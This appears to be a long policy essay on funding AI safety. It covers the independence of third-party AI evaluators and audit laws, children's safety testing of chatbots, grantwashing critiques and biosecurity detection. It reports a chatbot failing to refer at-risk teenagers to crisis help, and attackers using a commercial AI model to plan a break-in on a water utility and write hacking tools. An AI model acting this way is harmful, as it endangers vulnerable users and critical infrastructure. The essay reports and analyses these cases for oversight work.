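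Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks comes from METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have volunteered more than the question required. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which an honest evaluator could read as covering a job offer. But a checklist should also work for evaluators who are less candid than METR. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about interests from the 48 months before they submit a paper, and AEF-1 could easily copy that question. The shortage of specialists is a reason not to ban people who recently left a developer, but the report should still disclose their old jobs.

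AEF-1 does not allow a developer to control the evaluator that tests its own model, but Bak-Coleman points out that it does not expressly stop a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would permit the assessment. Nothing in the public announcements suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with ties to a competing drug company may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

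He also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it cannot remove an evaluator's fear of losing future access. No voluntary standard can remove that fear. But a standard could easily require disclosure of donors' stakes, at least for large donors, and AEF-1's authors may have found that question uncomfortable because of their own fundraising.

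The Forum's members wrote strict terms for developers and looser ones for themselves. They may have acted out of self-interest, or they may have written down the problems they knew from their own work. When a developer has just cut an evaluator's testing time to a few days, the evaluator will think about access before a colleague's previous job. Outsiders on the drafting group would have helped in either case. A medical editor, for example, would probably have noticed the missing 48 months quickly.

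The AI Evaluator Forum has since called for tougher terms. Its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, including Rob Reich, asks that evaluators working inside frontier companies have no other significant commercial business with them. This could prevent Apollo Research from assessing a developer that buys a lot of Apollo's monitoring software. The letter also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that continues if a report displeases the company. The signatories want someone to codify and enforce such conditions.

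### The developers' version

The developers' association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), has its own technical report on third-party assessment, which describes member companies' practices and is not a formal standard. Outside assessors can confirm a company's claims, make its methods more robust and supply expertise that its staff lack. The company's own teams carry out the main risk assessment, and outsiders complement it "where appropriate".

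Developers and evaluators write for different readers. The Frontier Model Forum's approach is for companies that want an outside evaluation. It lets each company decide when one is "appropriate", so no developer could fail to meet that condition. AEF-1 is for readers who want to know whether to believe the evaluation, so it sets conditions that an evaluation either meets or does not.

Developers know things that evaluators may not, such as how to let outsiders examine a model without letting someone steal it. A good standard needs developers' help with security, but it should not let them decide whether an assessment happens.

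The two groups of authors are also linked through funding. SecureBio, one of the organisations behind AEF-1, has received a grant, probably a small one, from the AI Safety Fund that the Frontier Model Forum manages. OpenAI and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) have added further sets of principles. Apollo proposes building each assessment around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. A developer can therefore comply with whichever text it finds easiest.

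### Illinois needs a definition of an auditor

These documents were voluntary advice until states began to require or license audits. Tech Jack Solutions reports that the Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 in May 2026. The governor signed it in July. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large frontier developers must hire an independent third party for an annual audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

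Its access rules are better than those in most voluntary agreements. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

According to DLA Piper (2026), the audit checks compliance with the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they manage catastrophic risks. This is narrower than a test of the model, and a developer with an undemanding framework could easily pass. A standard for the frameworks would be at least as valuable as one for auditors.

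The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants know what that means for company accounts because professional bodies and regulators have spent decades writing it down, but hardly anyone has done this for frontier AI. ISAE 3000, a general standard for checking things other than accounts, already defines the separate roles of the company, the client who orders the check and the person who carries it out. The audit firm BABL AI argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that this structure is sound but lacks content specific to AI. An auditor in 2028 might therefore turn to AEF-1 for best practice, although no legislature has approved it.

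Auditors must also show competence in the safety of frontier AI and be financially independent of the developer. Evaluators and others already use quite different tests of independence:

| Rule | What it excludes | What it may still allow |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Control by the developer whose model is under test | Control by a competitor; large gifts from the developer's staff |
| The Forum's September letter | Ownership by frontier companies, and other significant business with them | Large gifts from the developer's staff |
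| Illinois SB 315 | A financial interest in the developer | Unclear for gifts from staff and free computing |
| METR's own policy | Payments from developers and gifts from their current staff | Free use of developers' models |
| US heart specialists' rule | Votes by people with ties to the company or its competitors | Taking part in the discussion |

Transluce would clearly fail METR's test and might pass the Illinois one. If regulators don't define "financially independent", the first few audits could settle its meaning, and developers will choose who conducts them. Large consultancies are likely candidates. Anthropic already uses Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture can hire specialists faster than a charity can. But Accenture might also have other business with the companies it audits, which would count against it under the Forum's letter.

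Other governments are taking different approaches. Kalkar and colleagues list the American laws. In September 2026 California created an official designation for what it calls independent verification organisations, but did not require developers to use one. Auditors in the state must register with it by 2029. Connecticut will approve up to five such organisations in a pilot, and companies they verify can use the result as evidence in civil cases. A bill in Congress would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. The European Commission has published *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which gives the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

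Connecticut's reward encourages companies to volunteer, but it also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A company that hurts someone could show a court its certificate, and the victim would have to explain why the standard behind it was too weak.

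### When one funder pays for everything

Taylor announced that the OpenAI Foundation's model safety programme aims to support independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic safety research. A single funder can make sure these three fit together, but it can also unintentionally shut out other ideas.

Suppose a foundation pays researchers to develop a test for deception. It then funds a committee whose members know this test best and put it in the standard, and pays an evaluator to use it. A different test from a group without a grant might find problems that the standard test misses, but developers have no reason to take it because the law refers only to the standard. Everyone involved can be honest, but outsiders will find that hard to believe if the foundation also owns part of a developer whose models happen to do well on the chosen test.

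A foundation can block clauses in a safety standard by funding a minority of the committee that writes it. On a committee of 12 that adopts clauses by a two-thirds majority, a clause needs eight votes. If one foundation supports five of the members, those five can block any clause if they vote together, including a rule that evaluators must disclose donors' stakes in AI companies. If four members with other sources of money, such as a consumer group and a university, joined the committee, a clause would need 11 of 16 votes. The 11 members with no tie to the foundation could then pass a clause without the other five, if they all agreed. At $314,000 each, the four seats would cost about $1.26 million over three years.

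The extra members help only if they are independent of the foundation and of each other. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces many of the Forum's members to the same few donors, several of whom also invested in AI companies. It also links them to a network in which staff move between developers, charities and evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, sits on METR's board, was a founding adviser to Transluce and co-founded the AI Underwriting Company, which writes its own AI standards. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, the movement that provided much of the early funding for AI safety.

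Shared donors are better evidence of a shared view about which risks matter than of lenient reports, and METR was harsh about Anthropic's evidence on misalignment. Kalkar and colleagues complain that plans for verification concentrate on catastrophes and neglect everyday harms, such as a system that screens job applicants unfairly. They work for organisations that evaluate AI in ordinary use, so they would benefit from a broader standard, but the objection is reasonable. Groups that study discrimination or disability access would raise such problems early if someone paid for them to sit on standards committees, as would parents' groups when the standards cover products that children use.

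Making a committee's work public costs less than adding seats. The committee can publish each draft, take comments from anyone, reply in writing, and record each member's vote and funders. A journalist could then notice if five grantees of one foundation voted together against a disclosure rule. Members might speak less frankly in public, so the committee could keep its discussions private and publish only proposals, votes and reasons.

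Public money would do more to reduce dependence on donors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the UK, the United States, Kenya and the EU, has written guidance for third-party evaluators. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, the network's member institutes also published separate papers on narrower questions. For example, the Canadian institute wrote about what evaluators should share, and the French institute wrote about what to test first when time and computing power are limited.

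Governments can change their minds about what standards are for. In May 2026, NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, and it now describes the consortium's focus as innovation and adoption. One of the consortium's aims is to promote American AI. A private funder could keep paying for work on dangerous capabilities when a government loses interest in it, which is a good reason to have both private and government funding.

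Companies could also pay through a common fund. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support a large system of assessments, and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start such a fund. That would give the developers' association influence over who gets paid. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes a separate body that would both fund and accredit evaluators. This addresses the developers' influence but concentrates power in the clearinghouse, because an evaluator that quarrelled with it could lose both its accreditation and its income. Kalkar and colleagues insist that evaluators should not certify themselves or their own methods. The safest arrangement would probably give funding and accreditation to different bodies, though a field with so few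 specialists may struggle to staff both.

### Why an early private draft is still useful

A funder could reasonably wait until governments are ready to pay for standards, since the first draft of a standard tends to last. Evaluators build their procedures around it, lawyers copy it into contracts, and changing it becomes expensive. AEF-1 could lock in a definition of independence before anyone outside the field has had a proper say.

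Waiting to write standards also has drawbacks. The International Network's guidance came out seven months after AEF-1, and by then evaluators had begun to use the private standard. Without it, they would have had no common text to cite when faced with developers' contracts. The technology trade group CCIA objected to the Illinois law because no credible system of independent audits existed yet. It was largely right about that, but credible auditors may never emerge if everyone waits for them before writing the rules they would follow.

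A published draft is also easier to correct than an evaluator's unwritten customs. Bak-Coleman could identify the missing questions because AEF-1 has numbered clauses and a checklist that he could compare with real reports. Underwriters Laboratories was also a private body, and it began testing long before most public rules on electrical safety existed.

Funders can keep the first draft of a standard from becoming permanent by attaching conditions to their grants. A grant for a private standard could require a review after two years, with half the reviewers from outside AI evaluation. It could also require an open licence, so that a public body can take over the text and change it. For AEF-1, the review would be due in December 2027, a month before the Illinois audits begin.

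## Funding research and testing on children's safety

The Illinois audits and most evaluators' standards deal with catastrophes, but the harms to children that funders worry about affect individual children, through products they already use. In a 2026 survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or an AI companion, which is a chatbot that plays the part of a friend (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026). The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

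### Different harms need different evidence

Funders are mainly concerned with four harms: dependence on chatbots, self-harm and delusion, sexual abuse imagery made with AI, and damage to learning. A method that works well for one can be useless for another.

Nearly a third of American teenagers say that talking to AI is at least as satisfying as talking to real-life friends, according to Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that rates films, apps and other media for families. This doesn't show that chatbots make teenagers lonely, because lonely teenagers may use them more. Dependence develops slowly, so researchers have to follow the same young people for years to see whether loneliness or heavy use came first. If 1 per cent of light users and 1.5 per cent of heavy users developed a serious problem in a given year, researchers would need about 7,700 teenagers in each group for an 80 per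 cent chance of detecting the difference. At $100 per participant, that would cost about $1.5 million a year before salaries.

Research on self-harm and delusion needs to move faster. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, are suing OpenAI, which denies their allegations (SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026)). Testers can look for dangerous replies without involving a child by posing as teenagers, sending prepared messages, and checking whether the chatbot gives harmful advice or points the user to help.

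The Youth AI Safety Institute, which Common Sense Media launched in May 2026, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts. It ran the same script before and after 18 August, when OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. The Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that after the launch the chatbot still refused explicit sexual role play, but failed to refer users to crisis support in more than one in four of the cases where it should have. The Institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

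Repeating a test script shows whether a product has improved, although OpenAI may have changed other parts of ChatGPT in the same weeks. Scripted tests can't measure how many real teenagers were harmed, and they can miss delusions that build up over weeks of conversation, because few testers keep one conversation going that long.

Police and websites need tools to detect child abuse imagery. Older tools compare a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, so they miss newly generated ones. Software has to classify new pictures by their content, and it makes mistakes. Suppose a website receives 10 million pictures a day, of which 100 are illegal. A tool that catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless pictures will produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A grant for detection software therefore achieves little unless someone also pays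 for people to review the alarms.

Trials in schools are the best way to study AI's effects on learning. About 70 per cent of teenagers use AI for schoolwork, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute, but better homework may only mean that the AI did it. Researchers can give AI to randomly chosen classes and later test all the pupils without it. They have to assign whole classes rather than individual pupils because classmates share a teacher and help each other, and this means the trial needs many more pupils. To detect a modest effect (0.2 standard deviations), researchers would need about 390 pupils in each group if every pupil were independent, but about 90 classes of 25 in each group if a fifth of the variation in scores lies between classes. Adjusting for pupils' earlier test scores can reduce that number considerably.

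### Companies hold the usage data

Foundations can fund surveys of how often teenagers discuss their problems with a chatbot, but they can't buy OpenAI's records of the actual conversations unless the company agrees. Matias and Epps (2025) argue in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* that these records would help research on AI and mental health more than any other resource.

In the dispute over ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI answered the finding about crisis referrals with its own larger-scale data, which it said showed an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18 (Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*). Both claims could be true. Suppose the number of conversations that call for a referral rose from 10,000 to 20,000 while the share that got one fell from 80 to 70 per cent. ChatGPT would then have shown the hotline 14,000 times instead of 8,000, despite being less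 reliable. To measure reliability, outsiders would need to know how many conversations called for a referral, and only OpenAI can count them.

Another part of the dispute can be tested without private data. The Institute's testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parent received no alert. OpenAI told Fried that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The Institute thinks alerts depend on an account's history, because only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered them. Repeating the test on new accounts two days after linking them would cost very little.

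Regulators can demand data that researchers can only request, but they don't necessarily share it with researchers. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to supply statistics on minors' sensitive conversations and to describe their safeguards by age group. In December 2025, European regulators were still deciding whether OpenAI would have to give researchers data under the EU's Digital Services Act. G7 digital ministers have since called for better access to data on children's well-being (Digital Watch's *G7 agrees on the first common principles on protecting children online*), but their call doesn't oblige companies to provide it.

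Researchers can get some chats without the companies' help by asking young people to download and donate their own, with a parent's consent. However, a teenager who hides a troubling relationship with a chatbot from their parents is unlikely to volunteer. A better method would be for researchers to write the analysis and the company to run it on its own computers, returning only totals. An outside auditor would need to check that the company had included all the relevant records. A foundation could pay for the auditor and refuse to start a large study until the company had signed a data agreement. A developer that funds research is even better placed than a foundation, because it can offer the data along with the money.

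### Testing for abuse imagery can be a crime

Someone who tests whether an image model can produce child sexual abuse material creates an illegal image if the safeguards fail. Neither a developer's permission nor a grant makes this legal. Testers can instead search a model's training data for known illegal images, or check whether a filter blocks a request before the model generates anything, but these methods leave some doubt about what the model would produce if the filter failed.

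In November 2025 the British government proposed giving ministers the power to name AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). The Foundation finds abuse images online and gets them removed, and its reports of AI-generated abuse material had risen from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025. The government added the change to a crime bill already before Parliament. The amendments also cover testing for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without the subject's consent (Hanson (2025), in *Crime and Policing Bill*).

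Ministers first make regulations that set out a legal defence and the conditions for testing. Authorised testers who follow the regulations can then use that defence against the relevant criminal charges. The government also planned to set up a group of experts to prevent leaks of illegal material and look after testers' mental health (PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025)).

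The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which also makes it a separate offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for generating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The official text marks this offence as not yet in force. People who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime have a defence, but they have to prove it. A charity would be taking a serious risk if it removed a model's safeguards for a test and relied on that defence alone, and it would be far safer to get authorisation in advance.

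The change lets people test models before release but does not force developers to have them tested, so a developer that expects an embarrassing result can avoid testing. *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, a BBC article, reports that some campaigners think more still needs to be done. British authorisation gives no protection in other countries, so testers should not send images, or models altered to produce them, to colleagues abroad. Funders should make grants conditional on authorisation and include secure equipment, legal advice and counselling in the budget.

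### The main programmes

The sums range from half a million euros to $20 million a year:

| Programme | Sum | Who pays | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's youth work | No separate figure | The Foundation | Research first, then safety standards |
| Mental health grants, December 2025 | Up to $2m | OpenAI, the company | Research on AI and mental health at any age |
| Grants in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 2026 | €500,000 | OpenAI, the company | Twelve charities and research groups |
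| Teen development grants, September 2026 | $5m | OpenAI, the company | Research on ages 13 to 17 |
| Paris pledge, November 2026 | $2m | OpenAI, the company | Shared ways to measure AI's effects on children |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | $20m a year | Foundations, individuals and companies | Standards, product tests and research |
| ROOST | Over $27m for its first four years | Technology companies and foundations | Free safety software |

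Zaremba says the OpenAI Foundation's work on young people will begin with independent research into where AI helps development and where it adds risk. The results should then shape standards for products, schools and families. The Foundation has not said how much of its $130 million in resilience grants is for this work. Its recent announcements cover subjects including city services, farming and voice technology, but no grants for research on young people. It does help fund the Youth AI Safety Institute.

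OpenAI's largest fund for research on young people, described in *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), offers up to $1 million per project. A panel of OpenAI's own experts and advisers chooses the winners. They give credit to projects that can produce trustworthy findings, whether or not these favour AI companies, but also to projects that fit in with OpenAI's internal research. Studies of ChatGPT may get preference. Applicants must disclose their industry ties and explain how they would respond if a teenager revealed a danger.

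Each team must send OpenAI a final report. The company strongly encourages publication but does not require it, and the published terms do not include access to usage data. The fund covers ages 13 to 17, which leaves out the 9- to 12-year-olds who use chatbots despite the age limits.

SmarterArticles criticises OpenAI for not requiring teams to register their plans in advance, which would stop them from quietly changing the main question after seeing the results. It also points out that not requiring teams to publish does not guarantee their right to do so. Both criticisms are sound, though a university could address the second by insisting on that right in its grant agreement. SmarterArticles is less fair in saying that the timetable leaves room only for quick projects because teams learn of their awards in November 2026 and must report in early 2027. That report is only a progress update,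 with early findings "where appropriate", and applicants propose their own completion dates.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tests products instead of waiting for long studies. It compares itself to the organisations that crash-test cars and publish the results. Its philanthropic donors include the Walton Family Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and the Bezos Family Foundation, and its industry-related funders are Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and the social media company Pinterest. The published list does not give amounts (Youth AI Safety Institute), so parents cannot tell how much of the budget comes from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

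The Institute says it alone is responsible for its tests and has complete editorial independence. Current employees and affiliates of its funders cannot sit on its board of advisers, although former ones can. Bruce Reed, who heads Common Sense Media's AI work, said in an interview that companies have no say in the tests, the results or what the Institute publishes (Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*). He also said that companies "yell" all the time at Common Sense, which rates their products.

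Common Sense Media has other ties to the industry. In January 2026, it agreed with OpenAI to support a joint California ballot measure on children and AI, after the two had proposed rival ones. Its founder, Jim Steyer, is on first-name terms with the entrepreneurs whose products it wants regulated, and only half of its money comes from philanthropy (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids*).

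So far, the ratings show no clear bias towards funders. Before October, Common Sense Media had rated Anthropic's Claude a "moderate risk" and ChatGPT a "high risk", though both have links to funders. The Institute later asked OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT for Teens and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe. Like SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5, this is encouraging but doesn't rule out a slight bias.

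ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, gives away software for finding and removing harmful material, including child abuse images. Small websites often cannot afford such tools, which large companies already have. ROOST's first backers included Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox, the Knight Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

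Corporate funding is less of a problem for ROOST than for the Institute, because ROOST doesn't rate its donors' products and anyone can inspect its code. The donors could still influence which tools it builds first. They might favour software that finds harmful uploads over software that checks what their own chatbots tell children. ROOST could guard against this by letting small websites and child protection charities help set its priorities.

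### The "grantwashing" charge

In December 2025 OpenAI announced up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health. J. Nathan Matias and Avriel Epps, who study the social effects of technology at Cornell University and the University of California, Riverside, called it "grantwashing". By this they mean that a company gets credit for supporting science while giving researchers too little money and withholding the data they need.

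OpenAI's grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000. The median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918, more than six times OpenAI's maximum. Matias and Epps say that good research on mental health harms requires a series of studies, many participants, access to patients and support for people at risk. They expect underfunded studies to produce inconclusive results, which make the harms look more doubtful than they are. They also say that policymakers come to see the company as responsible and lose interest in regulating it.

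They also point to a precedent from 2019, when Meta gave six scientists $50,000 each to study Instagram and well-being. According to a later court ruling that they cite, Meta's leaders were meanwhile pressing the company's own researchers to change their work to limit its legal liability.

Taking technology companies' money can also make research harder. In their own projects, Matias and Epps found that grieving families who blame a company refuse to talk to scientists it has paid. Larger grants would not solve this, and stronger contracts might not either, because families have little reason to read them.

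The strongest defence of the grants' size is that OpenAI wanted smaller projects than large medical studies. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) asked for products such as datasets, tests and scoring guides, or for research on the slang people use to describe distress, which safety filters may miss. A team can do useful work of this kind for $100,000. Good Ventures' grant to SecureBio for comparing a model with a group of experts was only $37,000. OpenAI received more than 1,000 applications, so evidently many researchers thought the money was worth having. At $100,000 each, however, it could have funded only 20 of them.

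This reply answers the complaint about size fairly well for small technical projects, but it doesn't answer the complaint about data. A researcher can write an excellent list of self-harm slang without knowing how often ChatGPT misses those words in real conversations.

OpenAI's later programmes addressed some of the criticism. The September 2026 fund raised the maximum grant to $1 million, more than the median that Matias and Epps used for comparison, though it can make only five awards of that size. In November OpenAI pledged $2 million to the research network of an international coalition on children's rights and AI. The coalition brings together governments, UN agencies, companies and charities (Global Issues' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026)). Its charter has annexes on how to organise the research and communicate the results (Élysée's *Charte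 d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026)). Under the charter, research teams control their conclusions, and findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive (OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*). These publication terms are much better than the September fund's.

OpenAI has addressed criticism of the size of grants and, in one programme, concern about unpublished results. However, neither announcement promised researchers usage data, so OpenAI has not addressed the most important complaint.

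The total is also far below what the critics want. They suggest that AI companies spend 3 to 5 per cent of their research budgets on independent safety science, the share that the Human Genome Project spent on research into ethics, law and society. That would be at least $30 million for every $1 billion of research spending. OpenAI spends many billions a year on research, but its four programmes in the table add up to less than $10 million. The comparison is a little harsh, because the critics' percentage would cover all kinds of safety and OpenAI funds other outside work too. Even so, OpenAI could afford much more, though giving researchers data through a secure system might help them more than another $10 million.

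### How long children wait for protection

Whether a funder pays for research, product tests or enforcement affects how long children wait for protection. Suppose a team that won one of OpenAI's September grants studies teenagers for three years and finishes in late 2029. If a committee then takes three more years to write a standard, the standard will appear in late 2032, when someone who is 13 today will be 19.

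Product tests are much quicker. The Institute published its rating 50 days after OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens. But OpenAI disputed the findings, and the Institute cannot make it change anything.

Enforcement can also be quick once a law exists. California's law on companion chatbots, which requires companies to have procedures for conversations about suicide, took effect on 1 January 2026, eleven weeks after the governor signed it. Legal pressure sometimes works even sooner. Character.AI, a companion service facing lawsuits over harm to minors, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, and did so within four weeks. US private foundations generally can't fund lobbying, but they can fund lawsuits and experts who help state investigators. Campaigners want to go further and make respect for children's rights a condition of doing business (Save the Children's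 *Global coalition tells governments make AI safe children ahead UN summit*).

The delay before each method takes effect can matter more than how well it eventually works. Suppose a flaw harms 1,000 children a year. A product test leads the company to prevent half of those cases after about two months, while research leads to a standard that prevents 90 per cent after six years. Over ten years, the test alone prevents about 4,900 cases, the standard alone 3,600, and both together about 6,500. But if the company has only an even chance of acting on the test, the test alone prevents about 2,450 cases on average, fewer than the standard.

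Speakers at the Paris Peace Forum in November 2026 demanded that children never be exposed to untested AI models (The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026)). Companies could meet only part of this demand. Testers can run scripted conversations before a release, but studying dependence over the long term requires young people who already use the product.

Whether research should come before testing and enforcement therefore depends on the harm. It is already clear that a chatbot should refer a suicidal teenager to help and that an image model should not produce abuse images, so a funder can pay for tests and enforcement immediately. Whether chatbots cause loneliness or weaken learning is much less certain, and a rule written too early could take away something that helps. A strict limit on companion chatbots, for instance, might protect some teenagers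 but leave others with nobody to talk to.

The OpenAI Foundation's plan to start with research is better suited to studying dependence and learning than to addressing self-harm. Critics have a reason to doubt the choice because this approach is the least likely to cost OpenAI money soon, although the Foundation also supports the Institute's faster tests. Funders of long studies can require results every year, so that regulators can act on strong early findings and relax rules that turn out to be unnecessary.

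## Funding defences against misuse

Most teenagers who use ChatGPT will probably keep using it after OpenAI adds protections, so safeguards on that one product can do some good. But someone who wants to start an epidemic or shut down a waterworks can switch to another model. Some funders therefore pay for defences that don't depend on any model's safeguards.

### Why safeguards on models are not enough

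Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Leading AI companies restrict what their best models will do for hackers, but Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes fears that fast-improving open-weight models will bring AI-run attacks sooner than expected.

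Safeguards on commercial models also fail. The security firm Dragos studied an attack on a Mexican water utility. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude to plan the break-in and write hacking tools, and OpenAI's models to process the data they collected. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), they had never attacked industrial control systems before. They did not get into the utility's control systems, but Dragos warned that commercial AI had made such attempts easier.

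Skilled attackers may not need AI. In *The four pillars*, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads Coefficient Giving's biosecurity work, writes that Soviet scientists tried to cross smallpox with Ebola and engineered plague to resist more than 15 kinds of antibiotic. Like the OpenAI Foundation, he therefore wants defences that work against any germ, including ones nobody has imagined.

### Four layers against an engineered germ

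Biological defences can stop an attacker from making a germ, reveal that it is spreading, keep people from breathing it in, or treat those who catch it.

| Layer | What it does | A funded programme |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Makes dangerous DNA harder to buy | OpenAI lets SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders, use its biology model |
| Detection | Finds an outbreak early | The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio |
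| Equipment and clean air | Reduces how much of the germ people breathe in | Coefficient supports ProEquip, which works on stockpiling masks |
| Treatments | Prevents or cures the disease | OpenAI lets the vaccine organisation CEPI use its biology model |

Careful companies that make DNA to order check both the sequence and the customer. SecureDNA and Fourth Eon use OpenAI's life sciences model to improve this screening, and OpenAI covers the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. But an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't check, so Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) also invited campaigns for laws that would make screening compulsory.

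Coefficient expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026, and protective equipment and clean air were among its main priorities. The masks from one grantee, ProEquip, are for workers who keep critical infrastructure running. Another, Blueprint Biosecurity, works on protective equipment, germ-killing ultraviolet light and vapours that disinfect the air.

Several imperfect measures can stop an outbreak that none of them would stop alone. Suppose each infected person normally infects 2.5 others. If masks halve transmission, the number falls to 1.25 and the outbreak still grows. If cleaner air then prevents 30 per cent of the remaining infections, it falls to about 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. This assumes that the two measures work independently and that people keep wearing the masks.

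Coefficient supported SecureBio's earlier work on detection, but in its 2026 request for proposals it put detection outside its core priorities and said it was much less likely to fund such work. One likely reason is that masks and filters can protect people from an unidentified germ, whereas detection helps only if someone acts on the warning. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, Snyder-Beattie argues that simple, cheap measures such as masks and filters could remove the vast majority of existential biological risk if people used them everywhere.

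His claim is about threats to humanity's survival. Detection looks more valuable against an outbreak that might kill a million people, because few people will wear a mask all day without a warning. Early detection also helps with treatments, since vaccine developers usually need to know which germ they are fighting. Coefficient put treatments outside its core priorities too.

### Cutting detection from fourteen days to three

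Most disease monitoring looks for germs that scientists already know. A PCR test, for example, detects a specific germ and has historically been the simplest and cheapest method (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2026), but it can miss a germ that nobody thought to test for.

SecureBio uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample without anyone choosing a target in advance. Laboratory staff extract the DNA or RNA and prepare it for a machine that reads short fragments, usually from both ends. The two reads from one fragment are called a "read pair". Software then compares the fragments with known genomes and flags suspicious ones, such as a piece of a virus joined to genes that do not belong to it.

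Finding a rare virus in wastewater takes a huge number of sequencing reads because nearly all the genetic material there is irrelevant. According to Blueprint Biosecurity's *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection*, one type of bacterial RNA often makes up more than 60 per cent of the RNA sequences. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* puts the typical figure at about 1 billion read pairs per sample, so the grant's target of 80 billion a week means roughly 80 samples a week.

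SecureBio had already built a laboratory that could process more than 80 samples a week, but it ran well below capacity because each run uses expensive supplies. This part of the grant pays for these supplies, so the number of samples will probably drop again if nobody replaces the money when the grant ends.

The grant also extends SecureBio's nasal swab programme to three more cities. SecureBio's *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning* explains that some respiratory germs leave so few traces in wastewater that finding them there takes a lot of sequencing. But many of them are easy to find in an infected person's nose.

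The most important target is to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three. SecureBio plans to transport samples faster, automate their preparation, process more of them at the same time, and use extra computers when data arrive. It says most of the improvement comes from better organisation and operations, with little new research. That makes the target more believable than one that depends on a scientific breakthrough.

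SecureBio will also test whether its methods systematically miss any class of virus, and will hire outside consultants to look for gaps an attacker might exploit. Some of the remaining problems need research, and Blueprint offered up to $5 million for it. For example, specialists still have to examine each possible new relative of a known virus individually, and Blueprint wants ways to confirm a suspicious fragment within 24 hours. SecureBio helped to write Blueprint's call for proposals and may supply reviewers. Reviewers must withdraw from reviewing any proposal in which they have a conflict of interest, and Blueprint alone chooses the winners.

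### What eleven days are worth

Suppose the total number of people infected with a new virus doubles every three days, and 1,000 people have caught it when someone collects the sample that will reveal it. If the result takes three days, 2,000 people will have caught the virus by the time of the alarm. If the result takes fourteen days, about 25,400 will have, roughly 13 times as many (2^(11/3)).

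This calculation assumes that the virus spreads at a constant rate, that the same sample reveals it in both cases, and that nobody else notices it first. The speed of the outbreak makes a big difference:

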